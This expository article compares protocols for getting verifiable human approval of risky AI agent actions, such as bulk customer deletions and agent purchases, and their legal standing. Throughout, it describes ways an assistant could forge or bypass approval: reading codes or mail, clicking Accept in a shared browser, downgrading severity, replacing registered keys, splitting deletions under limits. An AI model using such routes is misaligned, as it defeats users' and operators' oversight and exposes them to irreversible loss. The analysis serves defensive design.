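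CIBA also takes more preparation, because a database company whose customers use 300 identity providers would have to register with all 300. AAuth removes most of this work by letting a server accept a person server it has never dealt with. But the company then has to decide which person servers to trust. A stranger's person server can't pose as Ines's, since the company identifies her by the server's name together with her identifier, but Ines herself might choose an untrustworthy one. To prevent this, the retailer could name one person server for its employees, and the database company could refuse tokens from any other.

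Even a reliable person server may not identify an accountable individual. AAuth defines a "person" as a user or an organisation, and its identity token shows only that this is the same person as last time. If the token represents the whole retailer, the company knows which customer to bill but not which employee agreed.

### When the agent can reach the phone, mail or browser

This works only if the agent doesn't control the second channel. If the assistant can also use Ines's phone, sending the question there doesn't rule out the forged approvals that Breckenridge and colleagues described.

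The damage depends on whether the assistant can only read the channel or can also act on it. If the assistant can see the notifications on Ines's phone, it learns that the company has asked about the deletion, but it can't approve the deletion if the prompt requires her fingerprint. But an assistant only needs to read a one-time code to be able to use it, as with the codes that agents fetched from email in the same researchers' experiments.

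Email is generally a poor choice for approvals. AAuth allows a person server to accept a reply to a message as consent. It also requires a person server that others can reach over a network to authenticate whoever approves. But if the server treats a reply from Ines's address as proof that she approved, an assistant with access to her mailbox can write that reply.

A shared browser undermines the designs that rely on links. If Ines is already logged in to the confirmation server and the assistant operates her browser, it can open CHEQ's page and click "Accept" itself. The company then receives an object with two valid signatures and an accurate description of a deletion that no person has seen. Rosenberg and colleagues assume that logging in is enough and don't try to establish that the user is human. In AAuth, a person server that runs only on Ines's computer may skip authenticating her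 if the operating system controls access to it. An assistant running under her account could have the same access.

CIBA usually makes it harder for the assistant to answer in Ines's place, because she has to authenticate on her phone. How much harder depends on the identity provider. If the provider accepts a tap on an unlocked phone, an assistant that can control the phone's screen, or control a laptop that mirrors it, can tap too. If the provider requires a fresh fingerprint or a passkey each time, the assistant needs Ines to authenticate. The company can request a particular strength of login, but the provider decides which to use, so the company should check the strength recorded in the ID token and refuse the deletion if it is missing or weaker than requested.

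The channel can also stop being separate later. An assistant that reads Ines's mail might use a "forgotten password" link to reset her account and register a different phone. The retailer can make this harder by requiring employees to bring a replacement phone to the IT desk. It can also keep the approval app off any device an assistant operates.

The database company can't see whether the retailer does these things, and knowing that most employees have a separate channel would help it little. Suppose 190 of the retailer's 200 employees have one because they keep their phones out of their assistants' reach. An attacker who wants to delete the customer records still needs only one of the other ten.

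## Signed receipts for a single approved action

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a single record that combines CIBA's evidence of who answered with CHEQ's signed description of the action. Ines signs the exact deletion with her own key, and anyone with the right public keys can check her signature later without contacting the service that asked her. The design is part of the EMILIA Protocol (EP). Version 12, dated 16 August 2026, is a draft submitted to the IETF.

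Each party has a fixed role. Ines's assistant is the initiator, which proposes the deletion. Ines is the approver, and the database company is the executor, which carries out the deletion. An operator runs the service that sends the request to Ines's phone and collects her signature. Schrock wants the process to be safe even if the operator is dishonest.

### The deletion in a fixed form

The process starts with an Action Object, a short JSON document that describes one action. For the deletion, it could look like this:

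```json
{
  "ep_version": "1.0",
  "action_type": "customers.delete",
  "target": { "system": "database.example", "resource": "customers" },
  "parameters": { "count": 1240, "list_hash": "sha256:7d1f..." },
  "initiator": "ep:entity:ines-assistant",
  "policy_id": "ep:policy:large-deletions@v3",
  "requested_at": "2026-11-09T10:15:00Z"
}
```

The `list_hash` value is a hash of the 1,240 record numbers, so the object identifies the customers as well as counting them.

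Because even an extra space would change the hash, EP requires the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, an existing internet standard that removes the spaces and sorts the fields by name. The fixed form of the deletion begins like this:

```
{"action_type":"customers.delete","ep_version":"1.0","initiator":"ep:entity:ines-assistant","parameters":{"count":1240,
```

The hash function SHA-256 turns this text into *h*, the hash of the deletion.

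A repeated field name is still ambiguous after sorting. Suppose an attacker writes `count` twice, first as 1240 and then as 12400. Some programs use the first value and others use the last, so Ines's phone could show 1,240 while the database deletes 12,400. Schrock requires software to reject any object with a repeated field name and publishes test cases for this and similar tricks.

### What Ines's key signs

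The operator then builds a second document, the Authorization Context, which ties Ines's approval to the circumstances in which she gave it. Its main fields each rule out a particular misuse:

| Field | Content | What it prevents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `action_hash` | *h* | Using the approval for a different deletion |
| `audience` | The database company's address | Presenting the approval to another company |
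| `policy_hash` | A hash of the approval rules | Using the approval after the rules have changed |
| `authorization_instance` | A random value for this attempt | Combining signatures from separate attempts |
| `nonce` | A random value for this approver | Reusing one signature as another |
| `expires_at` | A time, 15 minutes later in Schrock's example | Using an old approval |

The context also names the initiator and the approver. Software puts the context into the same kind of fixed form and hashes it to get the context hash *c*. In the strongest variant, *c* is the challenge for Ines's passkey. Her authenticator checks her fingerprint or PIN and signs, and the database company must reject the signature if the user verification flag is missing. Because *c* depends on *h*, her signature also covers the deletion.

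Ines's key also signs a refusal, which, unlike MCP's `decline`, shows that somebody used her key to say no.

The assistant can give its reason for asking in up to 280 characters and choose one of six categories, such as "irreversibility" or "uncertainty". Ines's phone must show the reason as plain text and label it as the assistant's unverified claim. An attacker may have influenced the assistant, so the approval rules must not loosen because of anything it writes there.

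### Changing 1,240 to 12,400

Before it deletes anything, the database company receives a bundle with the Action Object, the context, Ines's signature and proof that her key is registered. Suppose an attacker wants to use her approval to delete 12,400 customers and changes the count and the list hash to match. The company can detect this at several points:

| What the attacker does | Which check fails |
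| :- | :- |
| Changes only the Action Object | Its hash no longer equals the action hash stated in the bundle |
| Also changes the stated action hash | The context still contains the old *h* |
| Also changes *h* in the context | The new context hash differs from the challenge that Ines's key signed |
| Leaves the bundle alone but asks the database to delete 12,400 customers | The approved action differs from the one about to run |

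The attacker would need a new signature from Ines's key to pass the third check. The fourth check depends on how the company writes its software. If the software verifies the bundle and then runs whatever command the assistant sent, it deletes the wrong customers even though every signature is valid. One of EP's required tests therefore presents an approval for one action with a different action.

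The check returns "satisfied", "refuse" or "indeterminate". It returns "indeterminate" when the company can't obtain something it needs, such as the current list of withdrawn keys, and the company must not treat that result as approval. "Satisfied" means only that the evidence is in order, and the company still decides whether to delete.

### One approval, one deletion

As with MCP, the company has to keep track of which approvals it has used. At the start of each attempt, the company or a party it trusts creates and stores an `authorization_instance` value. When the bundle arrives, the company looks up the value and marks it as used.

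This can still fail if the assistant sends the bundle twice at almost the same moment and two copies of the server receive one each. Both copies of the server could read "unused" before either writes "used". The store must therefore check and mark the value in one indivisible step, so that the second copy finds it already used.

The protection covers only systems that share that store. If the company ran separate systems in Europe and America under the same address, each with its own list, each could accept the bundle once. A refusal or an expired request permanently ends an attempt, but the assistant can start another and ask Ines again, and she may eventually agree out of fatigue.

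### Checking the receipt without a network

After the deletion, the operator adds a record that the approval was used and enters the finished receipt in a log. The log is a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, covers every receipt. In Schrock's example the log holds 90,210 receipts, and someone who knows the root needs at most 17 other hashes to confirm that the log contains a given receipt. The receipt includes those hashes and a copy of the root with the log's signature.

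Suppose an auditor looks into the deletion two years later, on a laptop with no internet connection. Besides the receipt, the auditor needs the log's public key and a trusted copy of Ines's key or of the retailer's key directory. The check goes as follows:

1. Hash the Action Object and compare the result with the action hash in the receipt.
2. Hash the context and confirm that it contains the action hash.
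3. Check Ines's signature, and that her key was valid when the operator issued the context.
4. Confirm that the assistant isn't listed as an approver and that enough people approved.
5. Use the hashes in the receipt to recompute the log's root, and check the log's signature.
6. Confirm that the signing time and the recorded time of use fall before the approval expired.

EP allows only public-key signatures in this check. A MAC, such as the one an MCP server can use to protect its own notes, wouldn't help an outside auditor, because anyone with the key to check it can also forge one.

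The auditor still can't tell offline whether the retailer has withdrawn Ines's key since then, or whether a separate system used the same approval. A dishonest log operator could also show the auditor one set of receipts and the retailer another. To catch this, independent witnesses have to compare and sign the log's roots.

An attacker who steals Ines's key in December can also sign a context dated 9 November. The signature alone doesn't show when it was signed, so the auditor would need independent evidence of the date, such as a log root that a witness signed before the theft. Without such evidence, Schrock wants the result to be "indeterminate" if the order of events matters.

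### Who holds the key and who checks the signature

EP divides keys into three classes:

- **Class A** keys are in a security key or in the protected hardware of a phone or laptop. They sign only after a fingerprint, PIN or similar check.
- **Class B** keys are in software that the approver controls. They suit machines on which WebAuthn is impractical.
- **Class C** keys belong to the operator, who signs for Ines after she logs in. Schrock includes them only to describe older systems.

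With a class C key, the database company has only the operator's word that Ines agreed. A class B key on the laptop where her assistant runs could be even worse, because the assistant might be able to use it. The company should accept only class A keys for customer deletions.

Schrock also distinguishes three kinds of deployment, because a good key doesn't help if the software can delete customers without a signature. In the strongest, the database company checks the approval itself and refuses to delete without it. In the second, a program between the agent and the database checks the approval, which stops the agent from deleting customers by mistake but doesn't stop somebody who can change that program. In the weakest, deletions go ahead with or without approval, and the receipts serve only as records.

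Companies must state which kind they use. Schrock calls confusing a proven protocol with a deployment that nobody can bypass "the most common overclaim in this category".

### An initiator may not approve its own action

EP compares the names of the initiator and the approver and refuses if they match. The assistant therefore can't approve the deletion under its own name. Ines can approve it even though she gave the assistant the job, because only the assistant is listed as the initiator. GitHub is stricter with Copilot and doesn't count the approval of the person who assigned the work.

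Which rule is better depends on why the database company is asking. If it wants Ines's consent, she is the right person to ask. If company policy calls for a second opinion on large deletions, the approval rules should name her manager. The rules can also require several approvers, such as two out of three managers. Each approver signs a separate context, but all the contexts share the same `authorization_instance`, so an attacker can't combine one manager's signature from a request that failed on Monday with another manager's signature from Thursday's request.

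Schrock publishes formal models of these rules in three languages. TLA+ describes a system as a set of states and permitted steps, and a program then searches those states for one that breaks a rule. Alloy searches for counterexamples among all cases up to a chosen size. The models in these two languages check that:

- nobody can use an approval twice;
- no initiator approves its own action;
- an action can't run without going through the whole approval process;
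- an incomplete set of approvals gives no permission;
- no person or key counts twice towards the required number.

These results hold only within the models. If one employee had two registered names, the model would count them as two people. The TLA+ and Alloy models also leave out the key directory, the log, and the link between the passkey's challenge and the context, so the results can't show that Ines's fingerprint belongs to this deletion or that the registered key is hers.

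The third set of models uses Tamarin, a tool for analysing cryptographic protocols, and covers more of the process. One model includes two approvers, withdrawn keys and single use, and Tamarin proved ten properties of it. When Schrock removed the single-use step, Tamarin found a way to replay a receipt. This is some evidence that the model can detect a missing safeguard, without which its proofs would mean little. The model assumes perfect signatures and can't rule out programming errors.

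### A valid receipt for a request nobody read

Suppose the database agent's search leaves out a date filter and finds 12,400 customers instead of 1,240. Nobody tampers with anything afterwards. The Action Object contains 12,400, and Ines's phone correctly displays "Delete 12,400 customer records".

Ines is on her way to a meeting when the request arrives. She expects it because her assistant mentioned 1,240 records that morning, so she glances at the screen and puts her thumb on the sensor. The number in the request was 12,400 from the start, so every hash matches. The key is hers, her thumbprint passed, the approval is fresh and unused, and the assistant isn't the approver. The result is therefore "satisfied", and the company deletes ten times as many customers as she intended.

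With the receipt, the retailer can't accuse the database company of changing the number after Ines approved it. But the receipt doesn't show that she noticed the number, and Schrock explicitly says that a receipt doesn't establish comprehension.

An optional feature lets the phone's software attest to the text it prepared for display. Here it would confirm that the text contained 12,400, but it wouldn't prove what reached the screen. For the most serious actions, EP also requires a second display produced by someone other than the operator, perhaps the database company. The second display mainly protects against a misleading screen. It would also give Ines another chance to notice the extra digit, though she could ignore that display too.

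Schrock suggests that companies monitor how quickly people sign and how often they refuse, since signing very fast and never refusing are warning signs. Companies can also run drills, with the approvers' consent, in which the display doesn't match the action. Timing is more useful for spotting such habits than for judging a single approval, because the context that Ines's key signs doesn't include the signing time. Most importantly, EP is meant only for rare, high-risk actions, so that approvers keep paying attention.

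### Two projects called HARP

Two other projects have people sign approvals on their phones, and both use the abbreviation HARP. The first, the Human Authorization & Review Protocol, is a set of draft specifications mainly for coding agents. The second, HumanAuth, is an open-source product whose protocol is called the Human Approval Request Protocol. To avoid confusion, HARP here refers only to the first.

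In HARP, a program called the Enforcer intercepts each sensitive action, puts it into a fixed form and hashes it. The phone signs a Decision that contains this hash, the word "allow" or "deny", a nonce and an expiry time. The Enforcer hashes the action again and runs it only if the hashes match, so changing 1,240 to 12,400 fails here too. An approval can cover a whole session, but only for the same action. That limit makes HARP safer than the OpenClaw plugin described earlier, where approving one command could let the agent run others for half an hour.

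HARP's Enforcer runs on the agent's side. That suits Tomas, who wants to control what Claude Code does on his own computer. The database company gets no evidence from the Enforcer unless the company also asks for the Decision and checks it.

According to HumanAuth's *HARP Protocol Specification*, the phone decrypts the request, shows it to the user, and signs an encrypted reply. The reply contains a request number, the decision, the time and an optional note, but no hash of the action. Suppose the assistant's software sends Ines request 17, "Archive 12 test records", and she approves it. If the software then records request 17 as "Delete 1,240 customer records", her signature matches that record equally well.

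HumanAuth's *Add human approval to any AI agent* (2026), a newer product page, advertises receipts that are tied to the exact action, work only once and can be checked offline. Such receipts would fix this weakness, but the protocol's published message format has no field for the hash they would need. The page also promotes "Eight seconds, decided". The volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues typically took twice as long over a short prompt and still approved most of the unsafe requests.

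The three designs also differ in what the service between the agent and the phone can see:

| | EP | HARP | HumanAuth |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| What the key signs | A context with the action's hash | A Decision with the action's hash | An encrypted reply with the request number |
| Where the key is | In an authenticator (class A) | On the phone, in protected hardware if available | In the phone's protected hardware |
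| What the service in the middle sees | The action, except for values the parties have hashed | Routing data, and the action unless the parties encrypt it | Routing data but not the action |

HumanAuth protects the content of requests best, but its relay can still detect when each request arrives, whether the user has opened it and whether an answer has come back. The relay can also read the notification's priority, normal or high, which roughly indicates how serious the action is. The protocol specification describes the relay as "zero-knowledge", but HumanAuth's *Security Model* says this isn't true in the cryptographic sense. For paying customers, the relay keeps the encrypted messages for 30 to 90 days.

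HumanAuth also separates requests for consent from requests for information, which MCP doesn't do. But the agent's software sets the severity of each request, and by default a low-severity request requires only a tap. An assistant that controlled this setting could label the customer deletion as minor and avoid the fingerprint check. To prevent this, the database company would have to set its own minimum and verify that the phone had followed it.

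### Who vouches for the key

A signature identifies a public key, so someone has to record whose key it is. In EP, the retailer does this in an Approver Directory, which lists each approver's name, public key, key class, roles and period of validity. The directory links the name `ep:approver:ines` to a key, but EP leaves it to the retailer to make sure that the real Ines holds that key.

The operator must not control this directory alone. A dishonest operator couldn't forge a signature from Ines's key, but it could create a new key, register it under her name and sign with that, and every later check would succeed. Schrock therefore requires the retailer to sign the directory with its own key. If the operator maintains the directory, one of the retailer's administrators or several existing approvers must sign each new entry.

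An agent could get in the same way. Many companies let agents handle routine IT work, and such an agent might be able to add keys to employee accounts. If it could also use an administrator's key, it could register a software key as Ines's and pass the directory check. The retailer should keep the directory's key in hardware that requires a person's touch. It should also register employees face to face and use attestation to confirm that each new key is in a real device.

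*P2P Presence Verification* (2026), another internet draft, builds on such meetings. Two people accept each other's keys in person, and later approvals refer back to that meeting. This would work well between Ines and her manager. The database company can't meet every customer's employees, so it would still have to trust the retailer.

HARP allows registration by QR code or over another secure channel. It ties each key to a random device number that must not identify a person, so the company has to keep its own record of who has which phone.

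HumanAuth gives the agent's side more control. The software that runs the agent creates the QR code, the user scans it, and the software saves the phone's public key in a file on its own computer. A stranger who scanned the code first could become the approver, though the code expires after five minutes. A greater danger is that the assistant might start the pairing and answer it with a program that imitates the phone app, since the pairing steps don't require the app to prove that it is running on a phone. An assistant that can write to the file could also replace Ines's public key with its own.

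### Thirteen versions in ten weeks

EP is at an early stage. It is one person's proposal, and no IETF working group has adopted it. In August, the IETF's status page for Schrock's draft listed no responsible area director, the official who would guide it towards publication. Version 9 changed the intended status from "Informational" to "Standards Track", but authors choose this label themselves.

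Schrock published version 0 of the draft on 9 June and revised it twelve times in the next 68 days. Over the summer it grew from about 21 pages to about 49. Some revisions fixed serious gaps. Earlier versions named the bundle that the database company is supposed to check before it acts, but didn't define its format until version 11. Version 10 listed the audience among the signed fields but left it out of the example.

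Other revisions made the claims more modest. In early July, Schrock's summary promised to link an action to "a named, accountable human approver".

Version 7, later that month, replaced this with Schrock's narrower phrase "an enrolled approver key". Version 10 dropped the claim that a receipt proves what the approver's screen displayed, after Arun Thallapelly, who wrote another draft, pointed out that nobody could verify it afterwards. These changes make the draft more trustworthy, but one passage in version 12 still describes a receipt as showing that "a named person approved the exact action". The link to a real person depends on another specification, which *EP Architecture* (2026) lists as work in progress.

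Schrock's project has receipt checkers in three languages. They agree with one another, but all three are in the same repository. On 11 July, a Rust checker written by someone outside the project passed 164 test cases. Those tests predate the bundle format, and only Schrock's project has a checker for that format. *SD Succession Receipts* (2026), a draft by another author, describes how its own records could refer to EP receipts.

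The alternatives are also at an early stage. HARP is at version 0.2. HumanAuth offers an app and working code, but its product page and protocol specification describe different evidence. In September, the identity company iProov published a similar experimental design, HAPS, with test cases and a partial implementation, according to Gadgets Magazine's *iProov publishes HAPS framework for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026).

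Schrock also lists three required features that EP's own software doesn't yet have. The software doesn't process records of delegated authority, state in a receipt which kind of deployment produced the receipt, or lower its rating of an approval when only the operator has signed the key directory. A database company that used this software unchanged could therefore accept a key that the operator had registered in Ines's name, with no warning that the retailer never vouched for it.

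## Agent payments and liability for automated answers

Schrock's receipts require a person to sign each high-risk action shortly before it happens. That doesn't suit an agent meant to buy two concert tickets the moment they go on sale, while its user is asleep. Google and Mastercard have therefore designed systems in which the user signs limits in advance and the agent approves purchases within them. The seller still gets an automated answer, but can recognise it as one and check it against the signed limits.

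Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It works alongside A2A and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the rest of an online purchase. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, whose working groups will continue to develop it.

### One purchase, signed in two ways

An AP2 agent needs mandates, which are signed statements of what it may do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, defines two for every purchase. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card, and goes to the wallet (or whichever service supplies the card details) and the shop's payment processor. Either mandate can be closed, covering one finished purchase, or open, containing only limits. The two closed mandates contain the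 same hash of the shop's checkout, so an attacker can't attach the payment to a different cart.

Suppose Ines wants a pair of gold limited-edition sneakers and will pay at most $200. A shop has them for $199. (The product and both figures come from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.) If she stays to confirm the purchase, it works like this:

1. Her assistant fills the cart, and the shop signs a checkout for one pair at $199.
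2. The assistant drafts both closed mandates and passes them to a trusted surface. This is a screen that ordinary code controls, with no language model involved, such as a banking app or a separate part of the assistant's own app.
3. The trusted surface shows Ines the purchase, checks her fingerprint and signs both mandates.
4. The wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The shop checks that the checkout mandate matches its own checkout, then uses the token to take the payment.

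If Ines would rather leave it to the assistant, she signs first and the shopping comes later:

1. The assistant drafts two open mandates. They allow one pair of these sneakers, from this shop, for up to $200. They also contain the assistant's public key and an expiry time, which is one hour later in the documentation's example.
2. The trusted surface shows Ines these limits, checks her fingerprint and signs. She can now leave.
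3. The assistant finds the sneakers at $199, and the shop signs the checkout.
4. The assistant signs the two closed mandates with its own key.
5. The wallet receives both payment mandates and checks the price against the limit. The shop receives both checkout mandates and checks the goods.

At $205, the wallet would refuse to issue a token.

| | Ines is present | Ines is absent |
| :- | :- | :- |
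| What she approves | One pair for $199 | One pair for up to $200 |
| Whose key signs the final purchase | Hers | The assistant's |
| What the shop and wallet can conclude | Someone passed the trusted surface's check for this purchase | Someone passed that check for the limits, and the agent chose a purchase within them |

The label on an automated answer is more reliable here than the MCP field that a client could fill in with "user". The assistant can't pass off its own answer as hers, because its key produces a different signature. Unlike the assistant that makes up a "yes" in A2A, it would also gain nothing by doing so, because the shop accepts automated answers.

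A shop can also require a person's approval. If it can't tell whether a purchase meets the limits, it returns the error `unresolved_constraint`, and the assistant can then ask Ines to sign the finished purchase.

### When the agent's maker signs

In the arrangement described so far, Ines has her own key. It belongs to a digital credential from an issuer that the shop trusts, and the trusted surface signs with it. AP2 also allows a simpler arrangement, in which the company that provides the assistant shows her the purchase in its app and signs with the company's key. Shops keep a list of providers they trust.

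The shop then has only the provider's word that Ines agreed, as with the class C keys in Schrock's design. The provider must keep the agent away from the signing key, but a careless or dishonest provider could sign limits that Ines never saw. Relying on the provider's word fits badly with the same documentation's principle that payments should rest on "non-repudiable proof of intent from the user".

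AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. Its limits on purchases cap the damage, so an attacker who misleads a shopping assistant might get it to buy sneakers at a bad time, but not to spend $2,000 on them.

However, the cap depends partly on the agent's own software. After the assistant submits one purchase, it must not submit another under the same open mandate unless it receives a signed rejection. Wallets and card networks may refuse overlapping purchases, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If the assistant's safeguard failed and neither the wallet nor the card network refused the second purchase, Ines could be charged $398 for two pairs.

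Programmers could also get the limit wrong. The maximum price field should contain whole cents, so $200 is 20000, but one example in the documentation uses 100.50. A program that read 20000 as dollars would let the assistant spend a hundred times what Ines allowed.

Separating the two mandates also means the shop can see what Ines wants but not the most she would pay. But AP2 lets one company play several roles, so a shop that processes its own payments could learn that she would have paid $200 and keep that figure for her next purchase.

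UCP has adopted the pair of mandates. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* requires the checkout mandate to contain the shop's signature, so the buyer's side signs terms the shop has already committed to.

### Mastercard's three layers

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification that Mastercard developed with Google, follows the same plan. It builds up the evidence in layers:

1. The service that supplies the card details signs a credential for the key on Ines's device. It lasts about a year.
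2. Her device key signs either a finished purchase, in what Mastercard calls immediate mode, or a set of limits, in autonomous mode.
3. In autonomous mode only, the agent's key signs the finished purchase. This signature is valid for about five minutes.

In this scheme the second signature must come from the user's device, not the assistant's provider, which makes it better evidence than AP2's weaker arrangement. But Mastercard's limits last longer, between 24 hours and 30 days, while AP2 recommends the shortest time in which the agent can finish the task. In a month, Ines could buy the sneakers herself and forget that the assistant is still looking.

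Software can enforce only some of what a user asks for. In Mastercard's example, a user wants a racket and some balls for under $300 from one named shop. The amount and the shop are easy to check. Brand, colour and size are only informational, so a $280 racket in the wrong size could pass unless the list of approved items excluded it.

In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) promises on Mastercard's behalf that the record will let everyone resolve disputes quickly and fairly, but the specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope. The record can show that the racket cost less than $300, but not who has to pay for the return. Fourez also writes that in immediate mode the record confirms the consumer's presence, but it confirms only that somebody used the consumer's device key, and not every key requires a touch.

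Another weakness of a signed limit is that the signature remains valid if Ines changes her mind. If she cancels the order and the assistant ignores her, the order will still pass the shop's checks. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for banks, shops and card networks to find out what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a shared service that could record whether the permission is still active. This would work only if the shop or wallet checked the service before every purchase, and the service might collect a great deal of information about what people plan to buy.

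### Signing the deletion in advance

AP2's designers let others define mandates for actions besides payments. The database company could use one in place of the question "Delete 1,240 customer records?" On Monday, Ines would sign an open mandate that, in simplified form, could look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.deletion.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "deletion.count", "max": 5000 },
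    { "type": "deletion.last_order", "before": "2023-01-01" },
    { "type": "deletion.open_complaints", "max": 0 }
  ],
  "agent_key": "9f3c...",
  "expires": "2026-11-13T18:00:00Z"
}
```

This is a clear improvement on the 5,000-record rule in her assistant's settings, because the database agent can now see the rule, check who signed it and apply it. If 31 of the 1,240 customers have open complaints, it refuses. AP2's rules also require it to refuse if it doesn't recognise one of the limits.

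In some cases the mandate would also work better than a fresh answer. When Ines approved 12,400 deletions on her way to a meeting, she didn't notice the extra digit. A limit she had set calmly on Monday would have stopped that request. It would also protect customers who placed orders between Monday and Thursday, if the database agent checks each customer's last order date just before deleting.

But limits work better for money than for customer records. If the assistant buys the wrong sneakers, Ines loses at most $200, and the shop in AP2's example accepts returns for 30 days. A limit of 5,000 customers doesn't cap the harm in the same way, because it still allows 1,240 mistaken deletions, which the retailer may not be able to reverse.

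An assistant could also stay within the limit by splitting a large job, for example by deleting 12,400 customers in two requests of 5,000 and one of 2,400. AP2 has a budget limit for repeated payments that counts everything the agent has spent so far. A deletion mandate would need a similar limit on total deletions, and the database company would have to keep the running total.

Ines also can't write down conditions she hasn't thought of. Suppose the retailer's lawyers learn on Wednesday that they need certain old customer records for a court case. The mandate still allows the deletion on Thursday. An individual IETF draft from May 2026 points to a similar gap in Verifiable Intent, whose limits describe the transaction but not the circumstances when it runs. The draft proposes a family of limits for such circumstances and leaves the details of each to later work. Even with such limits, somebody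 would have to foresee the court case and include a condition for it.

Finally, the database agent would be checking its own work, because it chooses the customers and then decides whether they meet the limits. If its software misreads the dates of old orders, the same error could affect both steps. One reason to ask Ines was that she might notice something wrong with the list, and she can't do that on Monday, before the list exists.

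Prior consent could therefore replace her answer for clean-ups that the retailer can undo, for instance if the database company keeps deleted records for a month. For permanent deletions, the company should use the mandate as an outer limit and still ask her about the finished list. The limit blocks some mistakes that a hurried person would miss, while her review can catch others that the limit wasn't written to prevent.

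### Who is bound when an agent accepts

Mandates provide evidence for a dispute, but they don't determine who bears the loss. In the United States, the main law on automated agreements is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer, 49 states and the District of Columbia have adopted it. The exception is New York, whose own law neither provides for nor prohibits electronic agents.

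UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to act or respond without a person's review. Proskauer notes that AI assistants arguably meet this definition. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The Maine Legislature's version also covers contracts between a program and a person, and leaves contract terms to ordinary law.

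According to the model law's introduction, a machine's actions bind the person who uses it, whether or not anybody reviewed them. If Ines's assistant clicks "I agree" on a shop's page, she can't escape the contract just by proving that she never saw the page. An electronic signature requires an intention to sign, but according to UETA's official comments, that intention lies in the programming and use of the machine.

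This changes what the database company has to prove. To hold the retailer to the deletion, it may not need to show that a person answered. It needs to show that the answer was the retailer's act. Section 9 allows any kind of proof, including evidence of how well a security procedure identifies the sender. The strength of the case depends on how the "yes" came about:

- **Ines set the 5,000-record rule.** The retailer's employee used a tool to answer for the company. If she had the authority to do so, this is the easiest case.
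- **A colleague installed a script on Tomas's computer.** The script is still part of the retailer's software, so the retailer is probably bound, although Tomas decided nothing.
- **The assistant's model mistook "looks good" for consent.** The official comments make whoever employs a tool responsible for its results, because a tool has no will of its own. They also anticipate programs that act autonomously and suggest that courts may then interpret the definition differently.
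- **An intruder sent the answer.** This is hardly the retailer's act. If the retailer claims that an intruder did it, a bare `accept` gives the database company little to reply with. A signature from a hardware key that Ines has to touch gives it much more.

UETA's rule about electronic agents mainly concerns forming contracts, and the two companies already have a contract. That contract can specify whose approval a deletion needs. If it requires an employee to confirm, an automated "yes" doesn't satisfy it. The database company would reply that the retailer should bear the loss because the retailer's own software gave the false answer, and UETA doesn't settle the dispute.

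Section 10 may also matter here, because it can let one party undo an error that the other would have caught by following an agreed security procedure. If the retailer had agreed to have an employee check every deletion but let its assistant do the checking, it would have trouble using this rule, because it skipped the employee check.

Liability is also a problem when an agent ignores its instructions. In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for running shoes under $100, and the agent buys a pair for £250. The shop saw an ordinary order and may well have a valid contract. The user could try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but developers' terms usually disclaim responsibility. If those terms are unenforceable, the outcome is uncertain.

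A limit signed under AP2 would improve the user's position, because the wallet would have had the $100 limit on record when it paid £250. The user could then complain about a specific company that had the evidence and ignored it, instead of arguing about how an AI model interpreted the limit.

The federal E-SIGN Act accepts contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", but Proskauer finds that the Act does not fully explain when an action is attributable. One difficulty is that the developer programs the agent and the user only uses it, whereas UETA's comments treat programming and use as though the same person did both. If a developer secretly made its agent favour certain shops, the intention behind a purchase might be partly the developer's.

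### Keys under the signatory's sole control

Article 26 of the European Union's eIDAS Regulation sets four conditions for an "advanced" electronic signature. The signature must be uniquely linked to the signatory and able to identify them. Any later change to the signed data must be detectable. The signatory must be able, "with a high level of confidence", to use the signing key under their sole control.

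The last condition, sole control of the key, is difficult to meet with agents. If Ines keeps her key in a file that her assistant can read, she doesn't have sole control of it, even if the assistant has never misused it. A hardware key that needs her fingerprint for every signature fits the condition much better. When the assistant signs a purchase with its own key under AP2, the signature identifies the assistant. Her signature on the limits could still qualify if her device creates it. If the assistant's provider signs for her, the key isn't hers.

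Control can be a matter of degree. Suppose Ines unlocks her key for half an hour and lets the assistant sign whatever it needs to. She could argue that she controls the key throughout and that the assistant is only her tool. But in that time, a stranger's hidden instructions could make the assistant sign something she would refuse. The wording of Article 26 doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't mention software that decides for itself. The stricter reading, that Ines lacks sole control, seems better because the word "sole" means little if a third party can cause a signature.

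An answer that fails these conditions can still count as evidence, even if it was a click by the assistant. Under Article 25, a court can't reject an electronic signature only because it is electronic or falls short of the highest, "qualified" level. But only a qualified signature automatically has the same effect as a handwritten one, so with anything less, the database company may have to persuade a court that the answer should bind the retailer.

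The regulation also provides for electronic seals, which come from an organisation instead of a person. The organisation must control the key for an advanced seal, but the text omits the word "sole". A retailer that wants its assistant to answer routine questions could have it apply a company seal. The database company would then know that the answer came from the retailer and wouldn't mistake the seal for Ines's signature.

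The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/248* (2026), which is in force, sets out the formats of advanced signatures and seals that public bodies must recognise. The Commission has also proposed amendments to eIDAS, and Osborne Clarke's *eIDAS-Regulation and Digital Omnibus* marks them in the regulation's text.

### A signed maximum under EU payment rules

Kodathala and colleagues explained that EU payment rules tie each authorisation to an amount and a payee that the payer has seen. AP2's glossary calls this dynamic linking and describes it as a core requirement of strong customer authentication, the stricter identity check that regulators require for online payments.

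When Ines confirms the sneaker purchase herself, the trusted surface can show her the $199 price and the name of the shop. When she signs a mandate in advance, she sees a maximum of $200, and the agent supplies the exact price after she has left. If the mandate lists three shops, she also doesn't know which one will receive the payment.

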